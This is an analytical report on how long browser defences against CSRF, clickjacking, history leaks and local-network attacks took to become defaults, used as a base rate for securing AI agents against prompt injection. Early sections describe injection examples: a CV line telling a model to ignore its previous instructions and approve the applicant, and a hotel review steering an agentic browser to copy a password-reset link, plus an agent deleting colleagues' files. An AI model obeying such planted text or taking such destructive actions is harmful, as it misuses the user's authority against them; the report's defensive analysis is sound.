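# How long web security fixes took to become standard, and what that suggests for AI agent security

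## What is being compared, and when does a security fix count as having arrived?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it came from the user. Security engineers have had a name for the attack since 2022, but users' safety still depends largely on how careful each product's developer was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, advises each developer to learn about the problem, restrict what the system can do, mark outside text as data, and keep logs. A forecaster therefore has to ask how long it will be until users are protected without doing anything.

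Web browsers have a long record of such waits. This report compares four fixes: successive refinements of the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site reading content from another; SameSite, a cookie setting that limits when a browser sends a user's login with a request from a different site; Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that lists the scripts allowed to run on a site's pages; and HTTPS, which encrypts and authenticates web traffic. David C sees a similar history in SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a name or search field. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of break-ins passed before better defaults made the flaw rare.

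### What a browser keeps apart

A browser constantly runs code from strangers. Someone with a bank, a webmail account and a news site open in three tabs has downloaded scripts from all three, and often from the news site's advertisers too, into the same program that holds the bank and mail logins. The browser separates this material by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page of W3C, the main web standards body, gives the example of (https, example.com, 443) and (http, example.com, 80), which have the same host but are different origins, so a script from one cannot access a page from the other.

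Logins mostly work through cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives to the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. After a user signs in, the cookie usually holds a session identifier, which is all the site needs to recognise that user. Browsers traditionally attached the cookie whichever site caused the request. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that, without the same-origin policy, a malicious page could therefore request a visitor's Gmail messages and read the reply.

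The same-origin policy stops one origin from reading another's data but mostly lets it send requests there, because links between sites depend on such requests. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits that permission. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, part of a reference work for web developers, gives the example of a user who signs in to a bank and later opens an attacker's page. The page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, with the attacker as recipient and 1000 as the amount, and a script that submits it when the page loads. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank's server finds a valid session and transfers the money without the attacker having to read anything from the bank.

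Cross-site scripting (XSS) bypasses the policy by placing an attacker's script in a page that the trusted site itself serves. The attacker might, for instance, post the script as a comment that the site fails to clean. *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 computer security textbook, gives the example of a script injected into google.com, which a visitor's browser would run with Google's origin. The policy then doesn't stop the script from reading or changing what the site shows that visitor.

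### Agents and the confused deputy

An agent is an AI system that reads content and acts through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf. The tools can be a web browser, a terminal, a phone's operating system or almost any online service. An agentic browser has an agent built in. Its user can ask for a restaurant table, and the agent opens the pages, fills in the form and confirms the booking with the user's logins.

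An agent has to read web pages to do its work, and its language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page text in a single prompt. The model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote text that it later processed. In an agentic browser, the hidden line might be in a hotel review and tell the agent to open the user's mail and copy a password-reset link into a web form.

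Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, compares prompt injection in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) with XSS, where script and text also arrive mixed together in one page. Prompt injection resembles CSRF because both misuse a program's authority, a problem called the "confused deputy" since before the web existed.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills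 because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

The compiler held some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using at a given moment. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it holds for someone else. Adding permissions to the rules opened holes in programs that had been secure, while adding restrictions broke programs that had worked. The last version of the file-opening rule that Hardy wrote down needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, but could not direct it to the billing file without a token for that file.

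CSRF has the same structure. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the current text of the internet's cookie specification, treats "cross-site request forgery" and "confused deputy" as two names for one concern. The address of a request designates what to act on and the cookie supplies the permission, so an attacker who chooses the address also gets the permission. Engineers call permission that is attached automatically "ambient authority", and Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues argued in 2013 that it turns browsers into confused deputies.

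An agent with a user's logins is in the compiler's position, because it can follow an instruction in the hotel review using the permissions of the user's session. It can also undo the separation between sites by reading one tab and typing into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), the first systematic study of this problem, found that current agentic browsers frequently violate the policy. The parallel with the compiler is imperfect, because Hardy could repair the compiler by keeping its two authorities apart, whereas David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will remove the risk completely.

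Prompt injection is only one form of agent misuse, which covers any harmful use of an agent's authority, with or without an outside attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues warn, for example, that the people operating a system can send it malicious requests. Harm can also be unintended, as when an agent told to tidy a shared folder deletes files that colleagues need. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting would help protect those files, but even a perfect separation of instructions from page text would not. CSRF and XSS both involve an outsider using a user's authority, so the history of web security is most relevant to prompt injection and only loosely relevant to other forms of agent misuse.

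The protections compared here are platform-level defences, which the browser, operating system, agent software or protocol enforces so that individual sites and users don't have to set them up. A site can defend itself against CSRF by embedding a token, a value that an attacker's page cannot guess, in its forms. But MDN warns developers that they must then find every place where the site accepts a request that changes something. A browser that withholds cookies from cross-site requests at least partly protects even sites whose developers have never heard of CSRF. Defaults matter so much because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, most users never change them.

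### Five milestones

Estimates of how long the same fix took can differ by decades, depending on which events mark the start and end. To make the cases comparable, this report uses five dated milestones. The last column of the table illustrates them with an invented flaw that lets web pages send jobs to a visitor's printer without asking. The fix makes browsers ask the visitor first.

| Milestone | What has to have happened | Printer flaw (invented) |
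|---|---|---|
| Attack described | Someone has published an account of how the attack works | 1995 |
| Defence specified | Someone has published a design that others could build from | 2013 |
| First shipped | A released product contains the defence, even if only as an option | 2015 |
| On by default | Most users have the defence without choosing it | 2018 |
| Near-universal | Measurements show coverage of at least 90% | 2021 |

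The printer fix became the default 23 years after the first description, five years after the specification, and three years after the first release. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The three years cover the roll-out, while most of the 23 years passed before anyone had published a workable design. That earlier delay may reflect indifference, or the rarity of printers on networks, more than engineering difficulty.

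The starting date for prompt injection is also ambiguous. In 2026 it was about four years old counting from when it was named, or 38 counting from Hardy's paper, on the argument that the confused deputy is the real flaw. A fair comparison counts from the first account of each attack, CSRF and prompt injection, as a working technique. Counting from the first description of the attack for the web but from the first shipped defence for agents would give a forecaster a meaningless number.

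The first public draft is a better date for "specified" than formal approval, because standards bodies often approve what browsers already do. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), a notice from the group that approves internet standards, records that the cookie specification containing SameSite became a Proposed Standard only in December 2025, and Bingler describes the text as partly an effort to match existing deployments. For near-universal coverage, 90% of page loads is easier to reach than 90% of sites, since a small number of large sites receive much of the traffic. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

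### Base rates and unfinished cases

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something happened in past cases of the same kind. Forecasters start from it because predicting from the details of a single case tends to give dates that are too early. To explain why, Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, use the example of a building that opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. A browser defence must similarly be agreed on and released, and the sites it breaks repaired, before it is switched on. If five such steps each had an 80% chance of keeping to schedule, independently of one another, the chance of all five doing so would be about one in three. Kahneman and Tversky advise asking how long such projects usually last, which later work calls the outside view.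 Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people resist this approach because they tend to regard their own problem as unique.

The reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison, and choosing it involves a trade-off. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of forecasting a new book's sales. All books of the same general type provide plenty of data but may be too varied to be a useful guide. Books by the same author are a closer match, but the class may be so narrow that the new book falls outside anything seen before. For agent defences, the class of all software fixes would be large and varied, while four browser fixes resemble the case much more closely but are a very small sample. Kahneman and Tversky also accept that some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia will be found, have almost no relevant past. Where a class does exist,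 they recommend a forecast between the class average and one's impression of the particular case, and closer to the average the less predictable such outcomes have proved.

Some fixes are still incomplete when the data end, so only their minimum duration is known. Statisticians call these cases censored. Suppose three fixes took 4, 6 and 11 years and a fourth is still incomplete after 15. The finished fixes average 7 years, but that average leaves out the slowest case. Counting the fourth as 15 years raises the average to 9, which is still only a lower bound. The median is more stable because it stays at 8.5 years, midway between 6 and 11, however long the fourth fix takes. CSP, which sites must still opt into, is a censored web case, and prompt injection is also censored.

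Leaving out abandoned efforts distorts the picture further. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and expected to finish in about two years. One member, Seymour Fox, knew of comparable teams and, when Kahneman asked, estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. If the finishers were spread evenly over that range, the typical finisher took 8.5 years, but it took 9.5 years for half of *all* the teams to finish, and the share would never have reached 90%. The textbook took eight more years, and by then the education ministry had lost interest and no school ever used it. Fox's numbers were an informal recollection, and Kahneman calls their accuracy here a fluke.

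Browser security has its own abandoned projects. Lawrence mentions two filters that tried to catch XSS automatically, one in Microsoft's Internet Explorer and one in Google's Chrome. Both shipped and were on by default. Google later removed its filter, and Microsoft dropped its own from Edge, Internet Explorer's successor. A list of the protections in today's browsers would omit them, so an average based on that list would make fixes look quicker and more certain than they were. The filters count as failures, and the time taken to fix XSS, the attack they were meant to stop, doesn't end with their release.

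## How long did it take to close the gaps in the same-origin policy?

Browsers have relied on the same-origin policy since Netscape Navigator 2.0 in the mid-1990s, according to IPFYI's *The Web Origin Concept*, a reference page on the internet standard of that name. Users had the protection without choosing it, so the policy never had the slow roll-out that the five milestones measure. The long waits came later, for fixes to what the policy still let one site do to another.

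The same-origin policy had no standard of its own until December 2011, when *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) documented the model browsers had converged on over roughly fifteen years, which had "evolved largely organically". The choice of the origin as the unit of isolation is partly a historical accident. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts every student's pages under example.edu. The pages differ only in their path, so they share one origin and the browser doesn't isolate them from each other.

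Besides allowing the requests that CSRF exploits and SameSite cookies limit, the rule lets a page run scripts, show images and apply style sheets from any origin, and display another site inside a frame. The page can also read the height and width of an image from another origin, which can reveal information about the visitor. If a site served a large photo to members and a small icon to everyone else at the same address, any page could tell whether its visitor was a member of that site. Browser makers knew about these leaks, and Barth notes that they often weigh such risks against the benefits of letting sites interact.

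### Twenty years of leading websites

Much of the long-run evidence on these gaps comes from *How the Web Tangled Itself* (2017), in which Stock, Johns and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since 1996. For each year from 1997 to 2016, they took the 500 most important sites, opened the year's first working copy of each, and followed its links one level down. After discarding sites with missing or misdated copies, they had an average of 422 sites a year and 659,710 pages in all. The archive also keeps the headers each server sent, so the team could count the sites that had switched on a given protection.

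The archive's crawler cannot log in, so the study misses any protection that a site applies only to signed-in users, and its adoption figures are lower bounds for the sites it covers. Those are the most visited sites, which had the strongest reasons to protect themselves, so the figures probably overstate adoption across the web as a whole.

By 2016 the average site in the sample loaded scripts from almost twelve other domains, nearly twice as many as in 2011. Relying on the exception for scripts had become a normal way to build a website, and each of those scripts runs with the full authority of the page that includes it. Protections that sites had to switch on spread slowly. Internet Explorer had supported HTTP-only cookies, which scripts cannot read, since 2001, but sites in the sample only began using them in 2006, and a little over 40% did so by 2016. The team also built working attacks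 against the archived pages and found that between 12% and 14% of sites had an XSS hole in their browser-side code from 2007 to 2012, and about 8% in 2016. They concluded that growing awareness had at best offset the growing complexity of the web.

### Clickjacking

In a clickjacking attack, a page loads another site in an invisible frame on top of something the visitor will want to click, such as a game. When the visitor tries to click on the game, they instead click a button on the hidden site, where they are already logged in. The same-origin policy doesn't stop this because the attacker never reads anything across origins.

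Security researchers had discussed unwanted framing before 2008, when Jeremiah Grossman showed that a clickjacking attack could reach a victim's camera and microphone. Browser makers responded within months with a header called X-Frame-Options, which Stock and colleagues date to 2009 in Internet Explorer and Firefox and to 2010 in Chrome. The header lets a site forbid all framing, allow framing only by its own pages, or name the addresses that may frame it. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, issued a document describing the header in 2013, after all three browsers had it.

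Browsers could add support for the header quickly because it changed nothing for sites that didn't send it. Embedded videos, maps, payment forms and advertisements all depend on framing, and a browser that refused frames by default would have broken them. But this meant each site had to add the header itself. Use of the header began to climb only in 2012. It passed 20% of the sampled sites within two years of support in all three browsers and 40% within four, and was 53% in 2016. By then CSP had a framing rule intended to replace the header.

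This was fast for an opt-in protection. Stock and colleagues attribute the speed to how little work it took, since a site can add the header to only the pages at risk. They also found that using the header is a weak sign of a site's wider security. In the first two years that they could analyse, none of the sites using it had an XSS hole of the kind they tested for. By 2016, sites using it had such holes about as often as sites with no protections, though the samples were small.

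### Sharing data on purpose

Some sites have good reasons to read each other's data. A travel site might want fares from an airline's server, but the same-origin policy on its own forbids the travel site's script to read the reply. Developers got around this with a technique called JSONP, which uses the policy's exception for scripts. The airline wraps the fares in a small program, and the travel site loads it as a script. The travel site therefore has to run whatever the airline sends. The airline also has to check which site is making the request, because otherwise any page could load the same script and read data meant for the airline's own logged-in customer.

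Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) replaced this trick with explicit permission from the server. The travel site's script makes an ordinary request, and the browser lets it read the reply only if the airline's server includes a header allowing it. The browser leaves out the user's cookies by default. For the script to read a reply based on those cookies, the server must name the travel site's origin rather than use a wildcard that covers every site. Before sending a request that might change something on the server, the browser sends a short "preflight" request to check whether the server will accept it.

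CORS was in place by 2011, when Barth wrote. In the archive sample, it overtook JSONP in 2014 and reached 20% of sites in 2016, while JSONP never exceeded about 17%. A 90% adoption target would make little sense for CORS, because most sites have nothing to share and are safest without the header.

The more useful comparison is with postMessage, which lets two pages open in the same tab exchange messages. The browser reports the sender's origin but leaves it to the receiving page's developers to check it, and they routinely didn't. Stock and colleagues found that 48% of sites received such messages in 2016, and that more than half of those sites had at least one receiver with no check. Not every missing check is dangerous, and earlier research by Son and Shmatikov had found exploitable flaws in 13 of 136 distinct receivers. Stock and colleagues concluded that new features should be secure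 by default, as CORS is.

### Visited links

Since the web's early days, browsers have shown visited links in a different colour. The colour is most useful when an unfamiliar page links to something the reader has already seen, so browsers never limited it to links the reader had clicked on the same site. In February 2002 Andrew Clover pointed out on the security mailing list BUGTRAQ that this exposed people's browsing history. A page could contain links to thousands of addresses and use a script to read the colour of each. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, cited tests that checked 210,000 addresses a minute. Popular websites used the method to profile visitors, and companies sold it ready-made.

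Firefox had a setting that stopped the leak by turning off the colours of visited links, but readers and designers relied on those colours. In 2010 browsers adopted a compromise, which included telling scripts that every link was unvisited. Stamm (2010), in *turning off the :visited privacy leak*, announced that Firefox would also restrict the styling of visited links to changes of colour, and accepted that this would break the web, "but only a little bit". The first reader to comment on Mozilla's official announcement, Stamm's *Plugging the CSS History Leak*, objected that many sites put a checkmark beside visited links.

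The compromise hid from scripts whether a link had been visited, but the browser still drew visited and unvisited links in different colours, and attackers learned to detect the difference. Launchpad's *CVE 2010-5074*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes one such leak in Firefox before version 4.0. The browser ran different code for visited and unvisited links, so a page could tell them apart by timing it. Attackers also detected when the browser repainted part of the page.

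Chrome used to keep one list of visited addresses for all sites. With the full fix, it stores each address together with the site on which the user clicked the link and the origin of the frame that contained it. *Making :visited more private* (Seevers, 2025) explains that someone who follows a link from Site A to Site B will see it marked as visited on Site A, but a malicious third site that shows the same link cannot use it to detect the visit. A strict version would have annoyed readers of reference sites, because someone who reached an encyclopedia's page on brass from another site would find links to that page unmarked within the encyclopedia. Chrome therefore lets a site show its own pages as visited, on the reasoning that the site can track those visits in other ways.

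Kyra Seevers, a Google engineer, presented this design to the standards community in September 2023. According to minutes published by W3C (2023), she said others had already proposed variations on the same-origin idea, so a lack of ideas didn't cause the long delay. Chrome tested the new database in versions 118 to 121, then compared several variants in versions 128 to 133. In *Intent to Ship*, Seevers (2025) planned to release it to a growing percentage of users, with a pause at around 10%, so the team could catch problems before the full release. One colleague objected that the design existed only in a non-binding appendix to the CSS standard, which governs how pages look. Another replied that the standards group wanted to see it working before adopting it.

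The change arrived in Chrome 136, which Chrome (2025) announced on April 29, 2025, a little over 23 years after Clover's post. It did not cover iPhones or the component Android apps use to show web pages. By then, Mozilla had supported the proposal, but the team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, had not taken a position.

### Site Isolation

The measures so far depend on the browser's own code to keep two sites apart. For a long time, browsers ran pages from several sites in one process. Operating systems separate memory between processes but not within one, so browsers relied on checks in their own code to stop one page from reading another's data. Attackers who found a bug in that code could get past the checks.

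Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, meant that attackers could get around the same-origin policy without a browser bug. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. A script could use timing to detect those traces and work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read. If a bank's page shared a process with the attacker's page, the attacker's script could read the bank's data even though every same-origin check had worked as designed.

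Site Isolation gives each site its own process, so that another site's data isn't in the same memory. Google's engineers had started on it well before Spectre, to contain ordinary browser bugs, and Chrome already offered it as an option. It was hard to turn on for everyone because extra processes use extra memory, and because frames from different sites on one page had to keep working together across processes. Chrome also had to separate sites more coarsely than the same-origin policy does, because some older websites let their subdomains script each other. As a result, mail.example.com and shop.example.com can still share a process. Spectre made the work more urgent, and Chrome turned Site Isolation on by default for desktop users later in 2018.

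Site isolation needs fixes after release. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that the flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox 154 in 2026 included site isolation failures.

### Devices on the local network

A browser at home or at work can reach things that outsiders cannot, including the router, the printer and other programs on the same computer. The same-origin policy lets a public website send requests to them through the browser. MDN's *Local network access* describes a common attack, in which a malicious page changes the router's DNS settings, which determine where a computer goes when it looks up a website's name. The attacker can then send everyone on the network to a fake login page. The attack is easier because many people never change the router's factory password. *Private Network Access update* (Rigoudy and Luo, 2021) reports that attacks of this kind had affected hundreds of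 thousands of users.

A draft W3C standard of July 2014 restricted such requests, but the editors removed the restriction the same year. Mike West of Google returned to the idea on a mailing list in January 2016 with what he called a "kinder, gentler" version, and Barnes (2016) of Mozilla welcomed the discussion. The browser would send a CORS-style preflight request to the device and continue only if the device's response allowed it. Another participant warned that "private" addresses did not reliably show which devices were private, because under IPv6, the newer addressing system, devices behind a home firewall often have public addresses.

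In *Intent to Implement*, West (2016) used Chrome's usage counters to gauge how much would break if browsers banned public pages from contacting local addresses. Such contact occurred in about 0.9% of page views on weekdays and 0.5% at weekends, which suggested that some of it involved workplace systems. West named Spotify, Dropbox, GitHub and Plex among the companies whose software depended on these connections, and considered an outright ban infeasible. An engineer at Opera added that an older version of its browser had separated local from public addresses, and that the main trouble came from the login pages of hotel and airport Wi-Fi. The engineer said that people who saw an alarming warning there would switch to a less secure browser. West did not request approval to ship the proposal.

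Google later split the work in two. The first part barred only public sites that still used unencrypted HTTP. *Request for opinion* (Rigoudy, 2021) estimated that this would affect at most about 0.1% of page visits, spread thinly over many sites. But developers complained, so Google delayed the change from Chrome 92 to 93 and then to 94, which came out in September 2021. Sites could apply for a temporary exemption. Google repeatedly extended its deadline, finally to September 2023, but the exemption was still available in October 2024.

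The new rule made things difficult for the developers because most local devices can't use HTTPS, as certificate authorities issue certificates only for public domain names. A site that helped people set up a camera on their home network therefore had to connect to the camera over plain HTTP. The new rule blocked that connection if the site itself used HTTP. Moving the site to HTTPS didn't help, because an HTTPS page may not normally load content over HTTP.

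The second part, the preflight, was never enforced. Rigoudy and Luo's *Private Network Access* (2022) recorded a rollback in March 2022 after problems in Chrome 98. From version 104, Chrome sent the preflights but only showed developers a warning when a device failed to answer, so the team could measure what enforcement would break. In October 2022, Hao's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2022) reported that most of the requests didn't look legitimate and were probably attempts to identify users by their local network. The legitimate minority still mattered, however, and Chrome's *Private Network Access on hold* (2024) announced that compatibility problems had stopped a release planned for version 130.

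Google then left the decision to the user. In the new design, which Chrome (2025) opened for testing in June, the browser asks permission before a public site contacts the local network, much as a phone does before an app contacts it. The device doesn't need an update, which matters for a ten-year-old printer that its manufacturer no longer supports. If the user agrees, and Chrome can tell in advance that the request is going to a local address, it also relaxes the ban on mixing HTTPS and HTTP, which solves the camera site's problem.

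The same month, researchers found that tracking scripts from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had abused connections within the phone to follow millions of Android users across the web, according to *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the notice for a FOSDEM conference talk. The prompt became standard in Chrome 142, released on October 28, 2025 (Chrome, 2025).

The restriction still had gaps. The first release didn't cover WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, and Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* postponed adding them from version 144 to 147, citing the holidays and concerns from businesses. Android apps that display web pages through the system's built-in component got the permission automatically. Firefox's notes for version 150, in April 2026, announced the restriction for all users, but LWN (2026), a Linux news site, reported that Mozilla deleted the item within about a day. Mozilla's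 *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) then described a gradual release on desktop over versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow.

### Five delays compared

The basic rule was in place early, but its exceptions took decades to settle because people had built things that relied on them. The two longest waits had different causes. Browser makers accepted a partial fix for visited links in 2010 and tolerated the leaks that remained. The final design took only 19 months to go from its 2023 presentation to release. For the local network, a proposal existed from 2014, and most of the wait was spent finding a version that didn't break hotel Wi-Fi, office systems and home devices.

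In the table, a defence becomes the default when Chrome, the most widely used browser, turns it on for ordinary users. How long Site Isolation took depends on whether the count starts with Spectre or with the older browser bugs.

| Refinement | Gap described | Defence specified | First shipped | On by default | From description to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Frame-Options | 2008 | 2013, after release | 2009 | Never; 53% of leading sites used it in 2016 | Unfinished after 18 years |
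| CORS | No single attack | By 2011 | By 2011 | Sharing is off unless a server allows it | Not calculated |
| Visited-link partitioning | February 2002 | September 2023 | 2010 (partial fix); April 2025 (full) | April 2025 | 23 years |
| Site Isolation | January 2018 (Spectre); browser bugs earlier | Before 2018 | Before Spectre, as an option | 2018, on desktop | Not calculated |
| Local network permission | By July 2014 | July 2014 (restriction); 2025 (prompt) | September 2021 (HTTP sites only) | October 2025 | At least 11 years |

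## How long did it take browsers to block cross-site request forgery by default?

Chrome began withholding cookies from most forged requests by default in August 2020, about 19 years after the first known description of CSRF. The fix, SameSite, lets the browser check which site caused a request before attaching a cookie to it.

### A forged transfer under three settings

In the earlier bank example, a script on the attacker's page submits a hidden transfer form, and the browser attaches the bank's session cookie to the request.

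SameSite changes this last step. The browser compares the site in the address bar with the site that will receive the request. If they differ, the cookie's SameSite setting determines whether the browser sends the cookie. The browser always sends it under None, as browsers did before the attribute existed, and never sends it under Strict.

Under Lax, a request from another site carries the cookie only if it takes the whole tab to a new page, as clicking a link does, and is a GET request or one of a few other types that are not supposed to change anything on the server. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit things like orders and transfers. The table applies this to the bank, using the request types that *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino) lists for each setting.

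| What happens on the attacker's page | None | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden form submits the transfer by POST | Cookie sent | Withheld | Withheld |
| An invisible image or frame loads an address that triggers the transfer | Cookie sent | Withheld | Withheld |
| A script sends the whole tab to an address that triggers the transfer | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Withheld |
| The user clicks an ordinary link to the bank | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Withheld |

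Without the cookie, the bank treats the transfer order as coming from someone who is not signed in and rejects it. The third row shows the weakness of Lax, which is that an attacker can still forge a transfer if the bank's developers let a GET request move money.

Strict closes that gap but interferes with ordinary links. In Bingler's example, someone clicks a link in a webmail message to a project page on another site where they are already signed in. The browser withholds the Strict cookie, so the project site shows an error page. The specification suggests using two cookies, a Lax one that lets the user view pages and a Strict one that the site requires before changing anything.

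As with Site Isolation, a "site" here includes all subdomains of a registered domain. A request from a hacked blog.bank.example to pay.bank.example therefore counts as same-site and carries the cookie under all three settings. Partly for this reason, the specification still advises developers to also use secret tokens.

### Fifteen years of defences for individual sites

Compagna, Jonker and colleagues trace CSRF to a message that Peter Watkins sent to the BUGTRAQ mailing list in 2001, a year before Clover reported the visited-link leak there (*A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*). For the next 15 years, websites mainly had to protect themselves. The usual defence was a secret token, and in 2006 Jovanovic and colleagues proposed a program in front of the web server that would add and check tokens automatically.

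The same year, Johns and colleagues proposed Request Rodeo, which worked on the user's side instead. It relayed the browser's traffic through a proxy, which removed cookies from cross-site requests the user had not initiated. The idea was close to SameSite, but it only helped people who installed the proxy.

Browsers already sent a Referer header with the address of the page that caused a request, and a bank could have used it to reject transfers sent from another site's page. But many users and companies suppressed the header, because an address on a company's internal network might contain the name of a secret project. In February 2008, Barth (2008) suggested that browsers add a header to POST requests to identify the site that initiated them, as they already did for some cross-site requests made by scripts.

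*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, by Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, developed the proposal later that year. It also described login CSRF, in which the attacker's page signs the victim in to an account the attacker controls. If the victim then adds a credit card, it is saved to the attacker's account. According to a summary by the researchers' group, Stanford Web Security Research, they observed 283,945 advertisement impressions and found that networks widely blocked the Referer header, although it was reliable over HTTPS. Their proposed Origin header would avoid the privacy problem, but each website would still have to check it.

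In 2016, Mike West of Google and Mark Goodwin published an internet draft that let a site hand this check to the browser by labelling its cookies with the SameSite attribute. Compagna and colleagues date the specification to that year, but the draft they cite was numbered 07, so the design is probably somewhat older. Chrome supported the attribute from version 51, also in 2016. web.dev's *SameSite cookie recipes*, a Google guide for developers, lists Edge 16, Firefox 60 and Safari 13 as the first versions of the other main browsers to support it.

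As with X-Frame-Options, browsers could add SameSite without breaking anything, but very few sites used it. In a 2019 study cited by Compagna and colleagues, Luo and colleagues scanned the front pages of the 50,000 most popular sites and found the attribute on 93 of them.

### Chrome changes the default

Google announced in May 2019 that Chrome would treat any cookie without a SameSite attribute as Lax, and West wrote a draft proposing the same rule for all browsers. A site that needed its cookies on other sites' pages, such as an advertising network or a login provider, would have to mark them None and send them only over HTTPS. Google later abandoned a separate plan to remove these third-party cookies.

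Chrome started warning developers about unlabelled cookies in September 2019. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* (2021), a log kept by the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the rest of the schedule. In October, Google turned on the new default for half the users of Chrome's two earliest test versions, except those on company-managed computers. Businesses asked for more time, so Google delayed the beta trial from Chrome 78 to Chrome 79. It also gave administrators a setting that restored the old behaviour, either everywhere or for a list of domains.

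Chrome 80 came out on February 4, 2020 with the new default still off. Google began turning it on for a small group of users in the week of February 17, enlarged the group twice in March, and withdrew the change on April 3.

According to the log, Google withdrew the change because of "the extraordinary global circumstances due to COVID-19". West gave a fuller account the next month in a message that Veditz (2020), a Mozilla engineer, quoted in reply. The change had reached about half the users of the ordinary version of Chrome, and Google had withdrawn it because of "unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time". Sites had been breaking before the pandemic, but in April 2020 people suddenly depended on websites for work, school and public services.

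Google resumed the rollout on July 14 with the release of Chrome 84, and included anyone using version 80 or later. It raised the target to 100% of users on August 11, with each person getting the change when they next restarted the browser. The rollout took just under six months, including the pause of more than three months. Microsoft's Edge, which is built on the same code, followed with version 86 in October.

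Even then, the new default didn't cover everyone who used Google's software. Chrome on the iPhone runs on Apple's WebKit engine and kept the old behaviour. The component that Android apps use to display web pages got the new default only in apps written for Android 12 or later.

### The two-minute exception

Google softened the default to keep some logins working. When someone signs in to a shop through an account with another company, that company's page may finish the process by sending a POST request back to the shop. This request needs to carry a cookie that the shop set moments earlier, often to protect the login itself against CSRF. Under plain Lax, the browser would withhold that cookie and the login would fail.

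Chrome sends a cookie that has no SameSite label with a cross-site POST request if the request takes the whole tab to a new page and the cookie is no more than two minutes old. Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls this "purely a temporary solution". The cookie specification of December 2025 still allows the exception and describes it as temporary.

An attacker can still submit the hidden form for two minutes after a site sets its session cookie. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to log in. Khodayari and Pellegrino describe a page that opens a window and requests a new login to the target site through a login provider. If the provider signs the user in without prompting them, the target sets a new session cookie, and the attacker's page has two minutes to send its forged request.

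They tested 13 login providers and found that six allowed this, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 4,935 offered login through at least one of the six. That is an upper limit on the number of sites at risk, because many would also have used tokens. The attack also works only on users who have linked the accounts.

### Was CSRF dead?

Some people expected the new default to end CSRF. In 2019 the security researcher Scott Helme published a post titled *CSRF is (really) dead*. OWASP, a nonprofit that lists the ten most serious risks to web applications, had already dropped CSRF from its list in 2017. It did so because more web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, included protection.

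Compagna and colleagues examined the claim, first by measuring how many websites had prepared for the change. They repeatedly visited 3,534 popular sites between January and March 2020, and only about 10% changed how they used SameSite. The most common change was to set SameSite to None on some or all cookies. The team also logged in to 6,180 sites in April and May, and 92.3% had no SameSite setting on the cookies that kept users signed in.

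The researchers then checked which of 991 requests that change something in a user's account, collected from 74 sites, SameSite could protect. They estimated that the Lax default would protect about 84% of them, compared with about 5% in a browser without it, because few sites set the attribute themselves. The calculation applies adoption rates from one set of sites to requests from another, and many of those requests already had tokens. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that almost all the benefit came from the default.

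Most of the remaining requests used GET or legitimately came from another site, so Lax could not protect them. Sites could also opt out, and 116 of the 6,180 had done so by marking all their login cookies None. The team tested 20 of these by hand and found a CSRF hole in nine. Most of the holes let an attacker change a user's personal details, and one let an attacker change the password.

Khodayari and Pellegrino used the Internet Archive to check the 500,000 most popular sites every three months from June 2019 to March 2021. Use of SameSite jumped when each of Chrome's two rollouts began, then grew slowly. By March 2021, 18.9% of the sites with usable records had set a valid value, while 80.7% relied on the browser's default. Among the top 1,000 sites, the most common value, at 18%, was `None`, which turns the protection off. Large sites had more reason to do this because they are more likely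 to run advertising, logins or embedded content on other sites.

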